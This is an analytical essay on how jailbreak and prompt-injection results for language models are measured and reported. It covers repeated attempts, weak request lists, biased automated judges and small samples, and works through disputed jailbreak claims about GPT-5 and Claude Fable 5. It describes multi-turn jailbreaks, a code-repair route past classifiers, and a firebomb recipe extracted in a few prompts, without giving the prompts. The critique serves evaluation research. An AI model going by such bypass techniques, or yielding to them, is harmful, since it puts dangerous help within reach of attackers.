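A tester who depends on a developer for access and wants a low figure can report results for one attempt per goal. Developers also choose how many attempts to report in their system cards. VentureBeat reported that in a prompt-injection test in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 17.8 per cent on one attempt to 78.6 per cent by the 200th. With extra safeguards, it was 57.1 per cent by the 200th. Comparing later cards, VentureBeat found that Anthropic again gave results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's card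 for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks. Anyone who compared that score with an outsider's hundred-attempt rate would see a gap even if both testers had been scrupulous.

A tester can lower the figure further by requiring repeated success. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row, and got rates 12 to 24 points lower than with one verdict. The size of the drop is uncertain because they used very few requests and contradict themselves about how the judge's temperature affects the result.

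### Ten questions about politics

Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies forbid. Models complied with many of them without any jailbreak. The overall compliance rate ranged from 31 per cent for Llama 2 to 52 per cent for Vicuna, another open model, and reached 80 to 94 per cent in some categories. Rates this high mean either that the models were remarkably unsafe or that the requests were not very harmful.

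Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and favoured the second explanation. One "adult content" request was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They also checked the ten "political" requests against OpenAI's probable policy at the time, which prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy. Seven requests were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

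The one clear case asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. Several borderline requests asked whether the model could do something, such as help build a lobbying system, so a judge might count a bare "yes" as a breach. The two acceptable requests asked for policy proposals and social media posts without giving a subject, and Llama 3 replied by asking for details. Chu and colleagues presented their rate of over 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. Only one request in ten plainly fell under that ban, so their list was a poor test of it.

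Other lists have similar faults. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, one of the most widely used collections, ask for bomb-making instructions. Another collection includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. A third, MaliciousInstruct, includes a request for ideas for using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed.

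Chouldechova and colleagues also used the MaliciousInstruct list when they reran Huang's experiment, so some of the successes they counted may have been harmless, and the true single-answer rate may be below 20 per cent. Their point about repeated attempts still holds, because they used the same requests for every setting.

Mild or ambiguous questions raise the rate. A tester who wants a low rate can fill the list with blunt requests that every recent model refuses, or repeat the same well-guarded topic many times. Comparisons between topics are especially unreliable because nobody checks that the questions on different topics are equally hard. A model may look weak on adult content and strong on hate speech only because the adult-content questions were milder.

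Neither kind of list shows how often ordinary users receive harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test requests may still resemble those of actual attackers, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attackers' requests to compare them with.

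### What the judge lets through

Because a judge makes mistakes in both directions, the rate that a tester should expect to report differs from the true one. If "true rate" means the share of goals on which the attack really works, then for one attempt per goal

expected rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

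Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two equally safe models, each with a true jailbreak success rate of 0.5. The same judge grades 80 per cent of answers correctly for each model, but the first scores 0.46 on average and the second 0.60. The scores differ because the judge makes different errors on each model. For the first, it recognises 76 per cent of the real successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of the failures as successes, which gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For the second, it recognises 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly counts 30 per cent of the failures, which gives 0.60. A tester who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would not see that it favoured one model.

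Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that changing the judge reversed which of two models looked safer. When the judge followed fixed rules, the jailbreak success rates were 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, they were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

Repeated attempts increase false alarms as well as real successes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred. If the judge's errors are independent, the earlier formula applies to them too, and after 392 attempts per goal the tester will report a 98 per cent success rate.

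*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) provides the best-known evidence that automated judges lean towards finding success. Human labellers scored 1,361 answers from four models from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and the researchers compared those scores with the judges' verdicts. The crudest judge, which counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, scored answers 0.48 too high on average. Four judges that relied on a language model averaged between 0.15 and 0.35 too high, and HarmBench's trained classifier averaged 0.01 too high. OpenAI's moderation filter averaged 0.16 too low, so a tester could also have picked a judge that made a model look safe.

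Most of these judges checked whether the model was willing to answer, not whether its answer was useful. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals also tended to lower the quality of the answers, which made this problem worse. When the researchers applied the jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that had no refusals to overcome, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o, the answers got worse in both cases. An earlier team had claimed 43 per cent success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but the full answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

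The models were still unsafe against an attacker who could choose the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request. Such an attacker's average score was at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models in the main test, even with the stricter judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found the translation problem again in 2026. The table shows the success rates their three judges assigned to some of their tests. The first three rows combine results from three small open-weight models, and the last covers only Llama 2.

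| Test | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain requests, 100 attempts each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The language attack ranks first or last depending on the judge. Of the 50 answers to it that the researchers read, 31 merely translated the request back into English. The refusal-phrase judge gives the highest rate in every row. The classifier gave a much higher rate than the language model for the first attack, but much lower rates for the next two. A tester who wanted high figures on these tests could use the refusal-phrase judge throughout, and one who wanted low figures could pick whichever of the other two gave the lower rate for each attack.

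Newer judges are more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. The most accurate, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3 per cent of the time on one set and 95.2 per cent on the other, with false-alarm rates of 5.8 and 3.9 per cent. StrongREJECT's judge came second on both. JADES and one of the sets come from the same research team, which might have given it an advantage, but JADES was also the most accurate on the other set, which a rival judge's developers had built.

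The second set contains 330 answers, of which people judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply that JADES would count about 77 and that JailbreakBench's judge, one of the weakest, would count about 85. About 30 of those 85 would be wrong, and the judge would miss about 18 real successes, but these errors partly cancel out in the total. On this set, even a weak modern judge would have raised the success rate by only 4 points, from 22 to 26 per cent.

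*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that automated judges do little better than chance on the output of attacks. People labelled 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT's trained judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed that only 1,437 of them, roughly one in five, were harmful. They counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail, which favoured the judge. After the researchers corrected for false alarms, one attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request fell from first to last among the attacks compared.

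The two studies tested judges on different material. The first of Mu's sets includes plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and neither set is limited to answers that a judge had already flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked only at flagged answers, many of them from attacks that keep trying until something gets through. Judges are therefore least reliable in the kind of test that produces the highest rates. But nobody labelled the answers that the judge had passed as safe, so the study cannot show how many real successes the judge missed. Counting those would raise the estimate of the true rate again.

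### Fifty out of fifty

Even if the judge grades every response correctly, a test with few questions has a wide margin of error. An attack that works on 50 requests out of 50 could still have a true success rate below 100 per cent, because a model that occasionally resists may not happen to do so in that sample.

The usual lower limit is the lowest true rate at which such a result would still be plausible. If the true rate is q, the chance of 50 successes in a row is q^50, which falls to 2.5 per cent when q is about 0.93. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval therefore starts at about 93 per cent. For 48 successes out of 50, the interval runs from about 86 to 99.5 per cent.

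The two intervals overlap from 93 to 99.5 per cent, and a test of this size cannot reliably distinguish DeepSeek R1's score of 100 per cent in Cisco's test from Llama's 96. If the two models had been equally weak, both failed attacks would have been against the same model about half the time. A difference between 100 and 50 per cent would be far too large to attribute to chance.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 requests. Its true rate on such requests is probably below 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. The calculation treats the requests as independent, but test lists often contain many versions of one idea, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur's correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests in each family and ρ measures how alike their results are. With families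 of ten and a ρ of 0.1, 50 requests carry about as much information as 26 independent ones.

Small samples scatter results more widely in both directions without raising the average rate, which helps anyone who can run several small tests and publish the most striking result. An outsider can publish the highest rate, and a tester who depends on the developer for access can publish the lowest. The same bias arises unintentionally when only some testers' results get noticed.

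Small tests especially help a tester who wants to report that a model is clean. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of one harmful answer in a thousand would still have a 73 per cent chance of giving none across StrongREJECT's 313 requests. If the true rate were one in a hundred, 299 independent requests would be enough to cut the chance of a falsely clean result to below 5 per cent. A clean result on a few hundred requests can therefore be good evidence that a model lacks a common fault, but it is very little evidence that the model lacks a rare and catastrophic one.

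## Did the launch-week reports on GPT-5 contradict the pre-release tests?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Within a day, the start-ups SPLX and NeuralTrust reported that they had bypassed its safeguards, while OpenAI and Microsoft were still advertising its safety. SPLX also ran its tests on an older OpenAI model and published the scores, which readers can use to check some of its claims.

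### What OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed

According to a passage from GPT-5's system card quoted by CyberScoop, more than 400 external testers and experts took part in over 9,000 hours of pre-release testing. They prioritized violent attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injection and biological weapons. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* cites an OpenAI spokesperson's figure of about 5,000 hours, which may cover only part of the work. Neither figure measures how often the attacks succeeded.

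OpenAI cited GPT-5's results on StrongREJECT, the academic jailbreak test. SC Media describes them as comparable with those of two earlier models, o3 and GPT-4o, so OpenAI was not claiming an improvement on this test.

Microsoft, which sells GPT-5 to businesses through its Azure cloud service, was more enthusiastic. *GPT-5 in Azure AI Foundry* quotes Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, as saying that the company's red team had found "one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model". The only model Bird named for comparison was o3, which GPT-5 matched or beat. In a second announcement, Microsoft said the team had tested the GPT-5 reasoning model against attacks such as malware generation and automated fraud. Neither announcement gave success rates. Microsoft's finding covers only the reasoning model, not the two smaller versions of GPT-5 or the chat version.

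### SPLX's scores

SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports the results of more than 1,000 attacks under each of three settings. The testers left the system prompt blank in one, used a short set of safety instructions in another, and used a "hardened" prompt written with SPLX's own product in the third. SPLX calls the short instructions "generic" in one place and OpenAI's own in another. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher being better.

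| Model | System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o | None | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-5 | Hardened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o | Hardened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

Security covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, and safety covers harmful content and misuse. Business alignment covers whether the model refuses tasks outside its job, avoids promoting competitors and does not leak information. GPT-5 scored 100 with either prompt in another category, hallucination and trustworthiness. SPLX gave no figure for that category without a prompt and left it out of the comparison with GPT-4o.

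The overall score therefore mixes dangers to the public with problems that harm only the company, such as a shop's chatbot recommending a rival's shoes. Business alignment hardly makes sense as a test when the system prompt is blank, because nobody has told the model which company it works for or who the competitors are. Almost any model would score near zero, as both of these did.

This mixing probably did little to lower GPT-5's overall score. SPLX did not publish its category weights, but its table puts bounds on them. When SPLX replaced the basic prompt with the hardened one, GPT-5 gained 12 points on security and 24 on business alignment, and lost less than 6 on safety. The overall score still fell from 57 to 55, although a plain average of the four categories would have risen from 61 to 69. If SPLX used the same weights for both settings, safety must have made up roughly 70 per cent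 or more of the overall score and business alignment no more than about 15 per cent, so GPT-5's low totals came mostly from its safety results.

The blank prompt mattered far more. SPLX's best-known phrase, that GPT-5 was "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box", describes the model with no instructions. A business that builds a product on GPT-5 would normally write some, and a short safety prompt raised the score from 11 to 57. SPLX acknowledged in its summary that the basic prompt "massively improves" the results. The harsher phrase spread further, and both CyberScoop and Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* repeated it.

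### From a score of 11 to "89%"

Security Boulevard also reported that GPT-5 without a system prompt had "failed 89% of the time", by which it meant that the attack had succeeded. It evidently got this figure by subtracting 11 from 100. The same method gave it failure rates of 43 and 45 per cent for GPT-5 with the two system prompts, and 71 per cent for GPT-4o without one.

SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* turned SPLX's score of 11 into an "89% jailbreak success rate". Its next sentence gives GPT-4o's score of 29, so a hurried reader might compare 89 with 29 without noticing that a high number is bad on the first measure and good on the second. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) presents the 11 as a score for "enterprise readiness", which is closer to what SPLX had measured.

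SPLX's post contains no figure of 89 per cent. Subtracting the overall score from 100 does not produce a jailbreak rate, because the score also covers hallucinations, spam and the promotion of competitors. The mistake did not necessarily make SPLX's findings sound more alarming, since the same subtraction using the security score, which does include jailbreaks, would have given about 98 per cent. But the 89 per cent figure looks like a standard measurement, and readers may compare it with real attack success rates from other tests.

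### The products in the report

SPLX concludes that its Prompt Hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", especially in business alignment and security. GPT-5 did improve in those two categories, but its safety score dropped and its overall score fell by two points. Its security score of 55 is also hard to call enterprise-grade when GPT-4o reached 94 with the same product. The fall in the overall score may be noise. If the score were a simple share of about 1,000 independent attacks, chance alone could move it by about three points in either direction. At most, the overall scores show that SPLX's product made no clear difference to GPT-5.

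SPLX could use GPT-5's disappointing 55 to sell guardrails, just as it could use GPT-5's 11 to sell testing and GPT-4o's 97 to sell hardening. It argued that prompt hardening helps but that only real-time monitoring catches subtle failures, and it called a protective layer "like SPLX's Guardrails" indispensable. The post ends with a list of the company's services and an invitation to book a free red-team scan.

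Microsoft's announcement similarly presents Bird's praise for the model, then describes the filters and monitoring tools that Azure puts around it. Microsoft was selling both the model and the protection, so it had reason to call the model safe and still recommend additional safeguards.

### NeuralTrust's firebomb recipe

NeuralTrust showed that it could get GPT-5 to produce harmful instructions but did not publish a success rate. According to SC Media, it needed three user prompts to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Tenable, another security company, reported the same kind of result with four prompts. Both reports came within a day of the release.

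These demonstrations do not contradict the pre-release claims. OpenAI had not said that GPT-5 was impossible to jailbreak, and its spokesperson responded to the reports by saying the company was "continually improving safeguards". SecureWorld wrote that NeuralTrust and SPLX had both concluded that GPT-5's exploitable weaknesses had grown along with its capabilities. But only SPLX had compared GPT-5 with an earlier model, and without such a comparison, a successful jailbreak is not evidence that the weaknesses had grown.

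The demonstration also entered a public record of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) carries an AI-written summary and a warning that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The stated reason for the listing was that the use of GPT-5 had led directly to harmful content, but the user was a security company demonstrating its abilities.

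OpenAI had put much of its effort into a different danger, biological misuse. It has said that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, began attacking its safeguards against such misuse in May 2025, including those in GPT-5, as ongoing work not tied to one launch. In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer all ten of its biological and chemical questions. OpenAI still wanted to strengthen these protections a month after release, which suggests that it did not regard them as finished. Getting a firebomb recipe from GPT-5 is little evidence of whether they work.

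### GPT-4o's better scores

SPLX's most serious finding is that GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o overall in every setting, by 18 points with no prompt, 24 with the basic prompt and 42 with the hardened one. An unusually hard set of attacks would lower both models' scores, so it cannot by itself explain why GPT-5 did worse. Chance cannot explain gaps this large either, because the test used more than 1,000 attacks.

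Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's co-founder and chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that his team had expected a better result from GPT-5. He attributed the result to the developers' priorities, saying that a new commercial model has to top the rankings for skills customers want, such as writing code, and that scoring well on security matters less. He guessed that the two companies had chosen narrow tests that had little to do with what businesses need.

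OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-5 with StrongREJECT, a recognised test of jailbreaks that does not measure whether a company's chatbot leaks data or goes off topic. In the reply that CyberScoop printed, OpenAI did not dispute SPLX's scores or explain why GPT-4o had done better. Gojsalic's guess about narrow tests therefore has some support, although he offered no evidence about what the pre-release testers had left out.

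A test can favor one model even when it is run identically on both. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a new method, called safe completion, to give whatever help it safely can where an older model might have refused. A judge that counts anything other than a refusal as a failure would lower GPT-5's score for such answers. SPLX mentions the method in its post but does not describe its judge. GPT-4o had also been available for more than a year, long enough for OpenAI to patch it against well-known attacks and for SPLX to learn which system prompts worked on it. If SPLX developed its hardening on older models, the 42-point gap partly reflects how well its product fitted GPT-4o.

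GPT-4o's security score in the table oddly fell from 82 to 52 when SPLX added basic safety instructions, then rose to 94 with the hardened prompt. SPLX does not explain the drop. It may have happened because a system prompt gives a model something to leak, but then GPT-5's score of 2 with a blank prompt is hard to understand. Without the attacks and the models' answers, nobody outside SPLX can tell what the security score measured when the prompt was blank.

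### What later tests found

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, later included GPT-5 among the four American models in its evaluation of DeepSeek. NIST published no separate jailbreak figure for GPT-5, but Ticong puts the American models' compliance with harmful requests at between 5 and 12 per cent, far below that of DeepSeek's open-weight models. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Gojsalic's remark that GPT-5 was "on par with some open-source models and worse", though CAISI has its own reasons to favour American models.

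*aiXamine*, by Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (2026), is the closest academic counterpart to SPLX's test. They ran 46 tests on each of more than 120 models. GPT-5 scored 90.2 for resistance to jailbreaks and GPT-4o scored 51.4, the reverse of SPLX's order. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on safety alignment (97.5 to 95.6) and much higher on privacy (91.1 to 69.4).

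An appendix discloses that the model labelled GPT-5 is GPT-5 mini, so these scores may not hold for the full model. The jailbreak tests used attacks that were about two years old by then, and OpenAI had had time to train against them. The researchers sent each prompt only once. Their main judge was an OpenAI model, which might raise suspicions of favouritism, but a Google model used as a check gave almost the same scores across the whole study.

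Deniz and colleagues also show how much an overall score depends on its weights. When they weighted nine categories equally, GPT-5 came first and GPT-4o seventh. With weights chosen for research use, GPT-4o came first and GPT-5 third. With weights for a coding assistant, GPT-5 came first again and GPT-4o dropped to fourteenth out of fifteen. If the rankings in SPLX's categories had differed as much, SPLX could also have defended several different overall rankings.

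*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) covers a later version, GPT-5.1, with 30 attacks and one judge for all models. The average success rate was 29.5 per cent against GPT-5.1 and 74.5 per cent against GPT-4o, but individual attacks on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0 to 94 per cent. A tester who used only one of those attacks could have reported that the model resisted every attempt or that it failed almost every time, depending on the attack.

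### Dividing the gap

OpenAI and Microsoft published no results on SPLX's scoring scale, so the gap between their findings and SPLX's can't be calculated. Rough limits can still be set on how much softening, upward bias, and differences in measurement and version contributed to it.

Differences in measurement could explain most of the disagreement. In SPLX's own table, replacing a blank prompt with a basic one raises GPT-5's score by 46 points and GPT-4o's by 52, more than the difference between the models in any setting. The two sides also used different attacks and seem to have counted different kinds of failure.

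Those 46 points can be counted as upward bias or as a difference in measurement, but not as both. A blank prompt is a reasonable way to examine the safeguards inside a model, but SPLX also used the result to judge the model's suitability for business use, for which its score of 57 would have been the better guide. Someone who objects to that step could attribute all 46 points to bias, while someone interested only in the bare model would attribute them to a difference in measurement. The "89%" figure came from the press and adds nothing to the gap in SPLX's own figures.

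Updates after launch can hardly explain the difference between Microsoft's and SPLX's results, since SPLX published its report a day after the release. The choice of model may explain some of it, because Microsoft tested the reasoning model and SPLX does not identify its version beyond the name GPT-5. When Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2 four months later, turning on a little reasoning cut the success rate of its strongest attack by about 17 percentage points. A difference of similar size is plausible for GPT-5, but nobody has measured it.

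The best evidence that pre-release testers softened their reports is that GPT-5 scored 18 to 42 points below GPT-4o. If the testers saw such a decline and didn't report it, their reports were too mild. A general decline is unlikely, because GPT-5's close relatives did much better than GPT-4o in later jailbreak tests. But there may have been narrower declines, such as the loss of privacy that Deniz and colleagues found in GPT-5 mini. OpenAI and Microsoft may have missed such faults, or seen them and not mentioned them, and only the testers' own records could show which.

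## Was Claude Fable 5 jailbroken, and who had a reason to say so?

OpenAI answered the launch-week reports on GPT-5 with a short statement and kept selling the model. Ten months later, Anthropic took its two newest models offline three days after releasing them, because a report by outside testers had alarmed the US government. The two sides largely agreed on what the testers had got the model to do, but disagreed on whether it was a jailbreak worth worrying about.

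### What Anthropic claimed on 9 June

Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and released it in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 went to a small group of companies that defend important computer systems, through its Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, went to everyone. Its main safeguards were classifiers, separate AI programs that watched for dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

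Anthropic supported the release with test results. Participants in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Outside testing organisations had not found one for long hacking tasks either, although Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief testing window. An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about hacking, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

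These claims did not rule out other kinds of jailbreaks. In one internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short, usually simple hacking task. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks, which implies that some attacks had worked on the simple ones. It also thought that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

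A thousand hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak is limited evidence that none exists. If testers of a given skill find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000r), which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.003, or one discovery every 334 hours. The result is therefore compatible with a universal jailbreak that one such tester would find, on average, after eight or nine weeks of full-time work. More skilled testers might need less time, and the British institute's progress suggests that skill mattered a good deal.

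### Pliny's announcement

Shortly after the launch, a jailbreaker known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted several screenshots as evidence. Pliny also published the model's alleged system prompt.

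Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all large language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers.

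If some of the answers came from another model, those answers aren't evidence about Fable 5. A mix-up would have been easy because Opus 4.8 takes over flagged requests, though Anthropic says it tells users when this happens. SecurityWeek does not report which model Anthropic thought had produced the answers, or how many of the examples this applied to.

Anthropic's other objections concern how serious the jailbreak was. A model's trained refusals are safeguards too, so Pliny had a jailbreak in the usual sense if even one screenshot was genuine and showed something the model was supposed to refuse. Under Anthropic's narrower definition, a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Few of the jailbreaks that security vendors announce in launch week would meet that definition.

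Pliny is known for jailbreaks and had an obvious interest in announcing one while Fable 5 was news. A post reporting that the classifiers had held would have attracted far less attention. Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, and it relied on its own review of recent usage when it said that nobody had got dangerous content out of the model. The simple claim that Fable 5 had been jailbroken spread despite the dispute. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the well-known security blog Schneier on Security, reported that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", which could describe a trivial bypass or a catastrophic one.

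### Amazon's report reaches the White House

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that same week found another way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

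Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes Amazon's approach sound more deliberate. In that account, Amazon called officials to share a report on a national security threat, and at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

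On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that evening it imposed export controls. These barred every foreign national from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the finding as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic said the technique had identified a few minor, already known software faults that other public models could find without any bypass.

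Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known faults and new code in which they had planted faults. By her account, the supposed bypass was a request to repair the code, followed by manual work to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs. She argued that defenders need this kind of help and that it was not a bypass. The Miami Herald, summarizing an interview she gave to another newspaper, reported that she described the technique as a way around Fable's guardrails to the broader abilities of Mythos. That does not fit her own post, which is the better guide to her opinion.

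David Sacks, a science and technology adviser to President Trump, gave the opposite account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks thought that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

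Part of the disagreement was about how to describe the same output. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a fault. The company's statement of 12 June had mentioned finding and fixing faults, but not the exploit. Moussouris wrote of scripts that test repairs, and she may have meant the same code, because a common way to test a repair is to check whether the exploit still works. Whatever the reason for it, the omission made the first statement milder than the evidence.

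### What the re-tests could settle

Anthropic ran Amazon's examples on other models and reported that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same faults. It tried the single exploit demonstration on eight models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos.

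If the results are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already available elsewhere. Outsiders would need the report to repeat the comparison, and Anthropic had shared it privately. The claim about other models is still plausible, because a weaker model should be able to find known faults and deliberately planted ones.

But because these faults were easy to find, the re-tests provide little evidence about harder ones. If the same request would also have worked on code with a fault that only a Mythos-class model could spot, Fable 5 might have revealed something that no other public model could. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model must find a fault before it can repair it, so an attacker might use the technique to look for weaknesses. Sacks was worried about what the bypass might make possible, whereas Anthropic re-tested only what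 Amazon's researchers had obtained with it.

Nobody has published an example of the technique producing something that weaker models could not, so Sacks's description of Fable 5 as an unlocked cyberweapon goes further than the public evidence. Kahn also notes that, by Moussouris's account, the technique did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, which was finding several faults and chaining them into an attack without human help.

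About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting faults but not uniquely so, and that several other models could review code similarly. The signatories know from their own work what AI tools can do, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about rival models' abilities than about what Amazon found.

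### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, her first prediction was wrong, at least for this technique, but her second was right.

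Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had told Anthropic its changes were not good enough, and that the company had to make more.

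The two accounts are compatible, since safeguards can be stronger than any rival's and still fall short of what an agency demands. Both come from interested parties. Anthropic, whose safeguards CAISI was testing, reported the praise, while the criticism came from an unnamed official in an administration that had kept the models offline for weeks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats Anthropic's statement but applies the praise only to the new safeguards. It leaves out the praise for the original safeguards, which helps Anthropic most because the controls are harder to justify if CAISI thought those safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

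### What each party stood to gain

Amazon is not an unaffiliated tester. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied much of Anthropic's cloud computing and offered Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. It was also one of the first companies in Project Glasswing, and Moussouris says its researchers tested both Fable 5 and Mythos, the latter of which an ordinary customer could not have tested. But Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

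These ties gave Amazon conflicting incentives. As an investor, it had a reason to keep quiet, because Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public. As a competitor, it could gain from Anthropic's embarrassment. As a large supplier to governments, it had an interest in being known for reporting security problems. Amazon does not seem to have wanted publicity, since it took the finding to Anthropic and to officials and then declined to discuss those conversations. It is also unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

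Amazon is not a good example of an access-dependent tester either, because Anthropic could hardly shut out a major investor that also supplies its computers. Amazon had closer ties to Anthropic than a typical outside evaluator does, yet its report did Anthropic more damage than Pliny's. Pliny appears to have been the only named tester in the dispute with no arrangement with Anthropic, so the episode offers only one example of an unaffiliated tester's possible bias toward alarming findings.

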